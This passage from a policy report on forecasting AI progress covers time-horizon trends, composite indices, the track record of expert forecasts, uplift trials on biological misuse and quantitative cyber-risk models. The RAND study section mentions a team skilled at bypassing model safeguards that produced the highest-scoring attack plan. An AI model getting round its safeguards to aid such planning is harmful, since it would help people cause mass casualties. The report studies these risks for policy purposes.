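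When a model scores far above the trend, forecasters must decide whether this is a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. Suppose they expected a one-hour horizon and measured four hours. If growth then returns to an 8-month doubling time, forty-hour tasks are 27 months away. If the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months, they are 12 months away. The four-hour measurement is consistent with both cases, so only results from later models can distinguish them.

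Epoch AI looked for changes of trend in four measures of progress, including METR's time horizon. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record, used them to predict the later part, and repeated this as it added each new result. Testing predictions is better than comparing fits in hindsight, because a flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning models and for the rest gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had jumped ahead and begun improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

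The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts per task and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with confidence. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML results into time horizons and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.8 to 5.8. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's estimate. Growth rates seem to carry over across sets of tasks better than the horizons themselves do.

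### Composite indices

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different tests. Epoch AI built a similar index from mathematics benchmarks, in which the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

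Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer estimates all three together from the table of results. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. When an old benchmark becomes too easy, a harder one can replace it without interrupting the record. A fault in one benchmark also distorts the trend less than it would if the trend were based on that benchmark alone.

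The units mean little by themselves. Epoch AI set its mathematics scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, to match the ECI. Those 20 points do not correspond to any amount of work, whereas a time horizon at least refers to tasks that people can picture. A high score also does not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when the two models at the top of the ECI tried some of Epoch AI's real tasks, they fell short of its standard for its own employees.

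For governments, the bigger drawback of a composite index is that an average can hide a jump in one dangerous ability, just as a model's overall loss can. The index can show that general progress has sped up, but tracking hacking or biology skills requires a separate series of tests.

### Data that would show a change sooner

Simple statistics show how long it takes to notice a new trend. Suppose that developers release a leading model every $\Delta$ months, and that horizons typically scatter around the trend by $\sigma$ doublings. After $n$ models, the standard error of the estimated growth rate, in doublings per month, is

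$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}}$$

A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows by 0.125 doublings a month, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows by 0.213. To tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence, the standard error of the estimated rate should be no more than half the difference between them. If a leading model appears every two months and horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling (a factor of 1.4), this takes eight models over 14 months. By then, a horizon doubling every 4.7 months has grown almost eightfold. With half the scatter, it takes five models over 8 months.

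Part of the scatter comes from measurement error, which evaluators can reduce by adding long tasks and timing more people on them. Some also comes from real differences between companies' models, which more testing will not remove.

More frequent measurements also help. If evaluators could test a comparable version of a leading model every month, the wait in the first case would fall from 14 months to 11, provided the errors were independent. Developers save many versions of a model during training, and these can differ a lot, as AISI found with the two versions of Mythos Preview.

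Early news of a change in training methods could be especially useful for forecasting. The acceleration that Epoch AI found coincided with reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used when models run. Developers knew about these changes before outsiders had enough scores to fit a new trend line. A new method does not guarantee faster progress, but it gives evaluators a reason to stop relying on the old trend and test more often.

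Information from inside companies can be hard to publish and to interpret. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain how to combine it.

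## The track record of expert forecasts

A trend line reflects only past measurements. Experts can also consider new training methods, planned data centres and obstacles that have not yet affected any score, so governments often ask for their forecasts. Since 2021, several groups have recorded such forecasts in advance and compared them with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how capable AI models would become. Their forecasts were more accurate for some benchmarks and for AI's effects on jobs and economic output.

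### How organisers collect and score forecasts

The simplest method is a survey. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ*. Respondents pair years with probabilities, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2030. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers give substantially different answers when organisers frame a question differently, and that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field.

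Tournaments reward people for accuracy. Platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts from anyone who registers and let people revise them as news arrives.

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For $N$ yes-or-no questions, it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In 2022, a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting competitions) gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI systems did it in July 2025, so the superforecasters score (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts score (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, both much worse than 0.25. If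 AI had failed, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, both close to perfect.

The Brier score rewards honesty, because someone who believes an event has a 20 per cent chance gets the best average score by saying so. But we can learn little about a forecaster from one question, since events with a 2.3 per cent chance sometimes happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 20 per cent of the events they rate at 20 per cent come true, and checking this takes many questions. For quantities such as benchmark scores, forecasters usually give a range, and about nine in ten results should fall within their 90 per cent ranges.

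### From Steinhardt's contests to the persuasion tournament

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict the best scores models would achieve on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7 per cent by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the actual score was 50.3 per cent.

Forecasts were more accurate the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares Steinhardt's own forecasts with those of others. The best scores were 69.6 per cent on MATH and 86.4 per cent on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, both near the middle of the ranges he had published. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were far too low on MMLU again. At one point their median was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing methods would already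 give 74.2 per cent. He credits formal forecasting with some of the improvement, since he had earlier judged experts by what they said in hallway conversations. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that anyone had become good at forecasting AI progress.

The largest test from this period was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They made predictions and tried to persuade one another over four months, in four stages. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

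By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
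| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost far less by 2024 than it did, and they expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

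Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but did not clearly beat extending the trend. The Institute cautions that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a government that receives an expert forecast well below the trend line should ask the experts what they expect to slow progress.

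### A standing panel of experts

In June 2025, the Institute began surveying a fixed group every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. With a standing panel, researchers can see who changes their mind and score short-term forecasts while the long-term ones are still open.

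Models soon overtook several of the panel's forecasts. The median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The median forecast for the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed in December 2025. That score is imprecise because, as a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

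In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

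The same experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the eight months to the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original long-run rate. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours by 2030 implies a doubling only about every three years. The experts may have had reasons to expect such a sharp slowdown, but METR's data showed no sign of it.

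Among the 264 panel members who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose modestly, by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, on a ten-point scale where level 8 means as important as electricity. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for a comparable cost. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

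A median forecast also hides wide disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An official who hears only the median may not realise that a quarter of a panel expects something very different.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest forecasting error on record was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date was about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes.

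On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

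More recent forecasts were also wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as late as July and still about 2035 just before the announcement. Some of those predictions were out of date, because people do not always update them. The expert panel had given a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81 per cent and another quarter put it below 30 per cent.

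A median date of 2054 allows for an earlier solution, so the proof alone does not show that every respondent reasoned badly. Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. Alpöge guided Claude's early work and released computer code, so the proof might not have counted.

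### Where forecasters did better

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited the public to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
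| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are good forecasts, but later respondents had more information. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). o3 scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath, which already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. People who answered later could start from the new score.

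The respondents were also unusual. They came mostly through AI Digest's own newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Yet this half was no more accurate than those who expected it later. When a government chooses advisers, candidates' views of the distant future may therefore be a poor guide to how well they predict the next year.

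Outside benchmarks, the record was mixed. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. They gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. In a separate study of biological risk, experts also underestimated how much models could help.

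Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd observes that most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by late 2026, and that none has appeared. This is weaker evidence of skill than the benchmark results, since anyone who predicted no change would also have been right.

Some prominent people have overestimated how fast AI would progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists five well-known predictions whose outcomes are settled. Four gave dates that were too early, including the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five hand-picked predictions cannot show how often such claims fail. Todd judges that company leaders were usually only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to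 eighteen months.

### Why most errors ran one way

Todd, whose own forecasts were mostly too low, blames two mistakes. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress. When scores are low, steady progress multiplies them, so a score that rises from 2 to 4 per cent tends later to rise from 10 to 20 per cent, not from 10 to 12.

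Other forecasters based their predictions on how hard a test looked. Epoch AI found that some respondents expected slow progress on Cybench because its tasks seemed difficult, and did not extrapolate from existing scores. Some also thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. Steinhardt had listed several ways MATH scores might improve and expected only some of them to happen, but most did.

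The choice of questions may add to the bias. Researchers write new benchmarks to be hard for current models, and once a benchmark becomes well known, developers have a reason to train for it. No comparable incentive drives economic change. A company must reorganise its work, train its staff and trust the results before a better model changes its output. This difference may explain why the same forecasters underestimated test scores but correctly expected little change in employment.

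The errors are also not independent. If forecasters failed to anticipate reasoning models, that one mistake would make their forecasts too low for mathematics, programming and hacking. Ten misses with a shared cause are much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than ten unrelated ones.

A blanket correction is therefore risky. On Cybench, models improved about twice as much as the median forecaster expected, measured in log-odds of success. Doubling the expected gain over o3's score of 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified would have raised that forecast from 88 per cent to about 95 per cent. The result was 80.9 per cent, so the original forecast was already too high. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the project's staff, who expect unusually fast progress, also predicted scores that were too high on some benchmarks.

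Prediction markets may already be overcorrecting. After the Riemann proof, the price on one market implied a better than even chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028, up from 5 per cent a week earlier. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5 per cent was too low.

A safer correction would be to start from the recent trend on each measure, require a reason for any departure from it, and assign more probability to unexpectedly high results. Forecasts of jobs, output or public opinion would need their own track records. The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a survey in January 2026 covering scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people work. Its results will show whether forecasters who had seen the errors of 2025 corrected for them by the right amount.

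### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against using estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, because these estimates are speculation that only looks like measurement. Forecasters have no good set of similar past events to start from, and nobody can check their skill at predicting something that happens once or never.

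Brier scores barely distinguish between experts who disagree about the risk of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 5 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. If the catastrophe does not happen, their scores are 0.0025 and 0.000001, both nearly perfect. Rejecting the 5 per cent estimate with 95 per cent confidence would take 59 comparable occasions without a catastrophe. Accuracy on easier questions does not show which expert is right either. In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

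But the objection applies to some forecasts more than others. Anyone can check next year's score on a hacking test, and forecasters can build up a record on such questions within a few years. Narayanan is himself one of the researchers behind the expert panel.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that probabilities are defensible even for rare events and can help policymakers. Hickman works for Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts. In a comment on an essay in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI is unnecessary or harmful.

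Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, who study forecasting, argue more broadly that every policy assumes some prediction, such as that a travel ban will slow a virus. A government that declines to regulate is likewise assuming that the danger is small, distant or manageable later. Any particular probability estimate may still be unreliable, but if the government refuses to state one, nobody can examine its assumption. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (2021), Scoblic and Tetlock propose describing several plausible futures and then forecasting how likely each one is.

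Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, and the evidence on long-term forecasts favours that approach. A government that takes this approach can still use short-term forecasts, whose errors it can measure.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models now forecast general events about as well as skilled people do. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with superforecasters on its own test, ForecastBench (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

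Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Its earlier *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) notes that many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where data are plentiful. Anyone predicting a new AI capability has far less data to use.

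Models have done worse at predicting scientific progress. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUSP, a test built from 4,760 advances between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Six models were asked whether each advance would happen, by what method and when, and were scored on events after their training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79 per cent of the time. But no model got more than 53 per cent of the yes-or-no questions right, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57 per cent.

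All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. The test exaggerates this error because it includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who sensibly allowed for later dates would look slow on average. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem with a question they asked before anyone knew the answer. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6 per cent, they asked when it would reach 83 per cent. It did so in May, earlier than any model had predicted.

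People did better than GPT-4o in a small comparison on 100 AI-related events, answering 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly against the model's 52.5 per cent with the same evidence. However, they may have partly remembered some of the events, and GPT-4o was an old model by then. The newest models might do better on CUSP, but an example from November 2026 is not encouraging. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05 per cent, and called anything above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". If models, like people, tend to expect AI progress too late, a government that consults both will get forecasts that are wrong in the same direction.

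## From test scores to harm in the world

To estimate harm, analysts need information about people, defences and losses that no test of a model provides, so even a correct forecast of a test score is not enough. A model may outscore specialists on questions about laboratory work without anyone using it to hurt people, and many criminals using a model with mediocre scores may do great damage if defences are weak.

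### The factors behind harm

Analysts can write the harm expected in a year, $H$, as a product of five factors:

$$H = N \times p \times u \times (1-d) \times D$$

$N$ is the number of people who try, and $p$ is the chance that each would succeed without a model if nobody intervened. A model multiplies that chance by $u$, the uplift. Defences stop a share $d$ of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and $D$ is the average damage per success. Capability tests provide evidence mainly about $u$, and that evidence is indirect.

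One example is fraud by people who send companies invoices for work they never did. All the numbers in this example are invented, and an analyst is 90 per cent sure that each range contains the true value.

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who try each year | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success without a model | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Uplift from the model | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
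| Share that defences let through | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Damage per success | $20,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

The central estimates give 12 successful frauds and losses of $1.2 million a year, compared with $400,000 without the model. If the errors in the five factors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the losses runs from about $57,000 to $25 million. The number of people who try accounts for 57 per cent of this uncertainty (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale), damage for 28 per cent, and each of the other factors for about 5 per cent. A perfect study showing that the uplift was exactly 3 would narrow the range only slightly, to between $61,000 and $24 million. An exact count of the people who try would narrow it to between $160,000 and $9 million.

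Uplift is more useful to a government that only wants to know how much worse the model makes the problem, because the other factors cancel out. If the model triples fraudsters' success rate, losses triple, whatever they were before. But this assumes that the model changes nothing else. If it also leads twice as many people to attempt fraud, losses rise sixfold, and no experiment with recruited volunteers would detect the extra fraudsters. Uplift also varies between people, since someone who already succeeds half the time can at most double their success rate.

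### How uplift trials work

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and give both groups the same task. Ideally, the graders do not know which group produced the work. The uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it, or the difference in average scores if the task has no clear pass or fail.

In an early example from RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers had seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models. Four experts in biology and four in security marked the plans from 1 to 9. The RAND researchers combined the two kinds of mark with a geometric mean, which penalises a plan that is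 weak on either.

Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 and those made without one averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. The study had so few teams that it could have missed a real effect. Its figures imply that the models' effect could range from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better (95 per cent interval). One model also refused many questions, so the result partly reflects its safeguards.

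A team's makeup mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added a team skilled at bypassing models' safeguards, and that team's plan scored highest, although fewer experts marked it. The researchers attributed the team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. Two other added teams, which knew little about biology or language models, came last and third from last despite having a model.

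### From written plans to laboratory work

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 76 novices to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading models with some safeguards switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received training only in safety and in how to use language models.

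Four people in the group with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the group without. These numbers are too small to show much. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results from the trial suggest that models helped a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step than of the group without. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that a model would multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

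Novices gained far more on written and computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had tried, though the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

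One explanation for the gap between the two trials is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain only through practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that this was only part of the problem at Active Site. In one task, the original records showed that 56 people in the group with models chose the right materials and 12 of them succeeded. But their notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41 per cent, not 21 per cent.

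Many of the failures resulted from bad advice, and models released in 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience to stop them.

Repeating such trials quickly is difficult. METR (2026) puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, comparable to that of a leading biology benchmark, but four people worked on it for over a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests running large trials about every six months to check whether developers' quick tests of each new model can be trusted. This would suit models that a company hosts, because the company can tighten safeguards if a trial finds a danger, but not open-weight models, which no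 one can recall.

It is also unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate uplift in the real world. Active Site supplied the materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which made success easier. But a determined attacker might learn to use models better than the volunteers did. A different danger is that models could help experts design something new. METR expects trials of this to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and researchers would have to define success for work nobody has done before.

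### What experts think a dangerous ability would do

Since trials cannot measure how many people would misuse a model, researchers also ask experts to estimate the overall risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters on how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, but at 1.5 per cent if models could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The increase amounts to at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

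Most participants thought models would not reach this level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore implied that the higher risk already applied.

A second survey casts doubt on that reading. After o3 had passed the virology test, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how likely a very similar kind of outbreak was in 2028 (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Their median estimate was still 0.3 per cent. The two groups were different, but one plausible explanation is that passing the test seemed less alarming once it had happened.

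The 77 forecasters also predicted the Active Site results. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of novices with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the group furthest off, with a median of 40 per cent. The forecasters who answered again after learning the results lowered their median estimate of the risk only slightly, to 0.2 per cent.

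Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a later trial found success rates of 25 per cent with models and 5 per cent without. The median estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7 per cent, even though the laboratory success rate was five times higher with models. A smaller increase in risk makes sense, because the definition of an outbreak included accidents, which help from models might not affect, and because a novice who can do the laboratory work must also obtain materials and avoid detection.

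Experts in the first survey estimated a much lower risk with safeguards in place. If models enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent. That estimate fell to 0.4 per cent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase, if two measures were adopted together. Developers would keep their leading models' parameters private and make the safeguards hard to bypass, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These estimates are expert opinions, not measurements of how well the safeguards work, and the lower estimate does not apply if equally capable open-weight models are available.

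### Quantitative risk models

A risk model is meant to replace a single opinion about the total risk with separate estimates of each factor. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, each for a different type of cyberattack. They used four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They accounted for defences in the chance of success, which they broke down into the steps of an attack.

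The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers who made little or no use of AI, drawing on past cases and reports about criminal groups. Nine security experts then estimated how the factors for one of the nine attacks would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. The experts discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts to cover all nine attacks, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values.

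Finally, a computer picked a value for each factor at random from the range an estimator had given, calculated the annual damage, and repeated this many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained the increase in all seven. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed most about AI systems that could solve the hardest tasks. The simulated experts often predicted smaller increases in these quantities and were more confident. Replacing human experts with language models could therefore make the results look more certain than they are.

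### Learning from terrorism insurance

Insurers usually set prices from past losses, but there are hardly any from AI disasters. They faced the same problem with terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025) describes the American solution, in which the federal government covers part of insurers' losses from attacks it certifies as terrorism.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to copy one part of this programme for AI. In that part, the Treasury publishes a detailed attack scenario each year and asks insurers how much they would lose. The 2026 scenario combines an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, and it specifies how long services take to recover. All insurers except small ones must answer, and the Treasury receives the results combined and without names. Estimated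 losses in one past scenario, which involved nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

An AI disaster might spread across many countries and set off other disasters, so its damage could be much harder to estimate than that of a bomb in one city. Carpenter and colleagues reply that much of the damage would be of kinds insurers already know. If an attack takes down a cloud provider, for example, the outage costs customers about the same whether or not the attacker used AI. They also point out that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, yet a working market for terrorism insurance now exists.

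They also argue that the exercise would calm exaggerated fears, because insurers give little weight to the least plausible disasters. This is less convincing, since the insurers would be estimating the cost of a scenario that the Treasury has chosen. Their estimates help measure $D$, the damage per success, but don't include the probability of the event. A government would still need other evidence to estimate the expected loss or a fair premium.

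### The charge of false precision

An estimate made by multiplying five guesses can look scientific. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of human extinction risk on these grounds, and their objection also applies here. A minister who hears that invoice fraud will cost $1.2 million may not realise that the analyst would also have accepted $100,000 or $10 million.

Murray and colleagues reply that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Suppose two analysts both expect $1.2 million in invoice losses. One expects 5,000 fraudsters and $20,000 of damage from each success, and the other expects 200 fraudsters and $500,000. The first analyst would favour cheap checks at every company, while the second would favour tracking down a few skilled groups. Calling the risk "moderate" would hide this disagreement. This is a good argument for publishing the whole calculation,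 but not for quoting only the total.

Explicit assumptions can still be wrong, and decades without a catastrophe would barely help distinguish an annual risk of 0.3 per cent from one of 1.5 per cent. The factors can also depend on each other, for example when a better tool attracts more attackers, and no risk model includes an attack that its designers never imagined. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

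### Missing records

Risk modellers rely on expert judgement largely because they lack data. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that many organisations do not publish their security breaches, attackers do not report their attempts, and information is especially poor on rare, costly events. Damage can also spread from one organisation's systems to another's, so one victim's report may understate the total harm.

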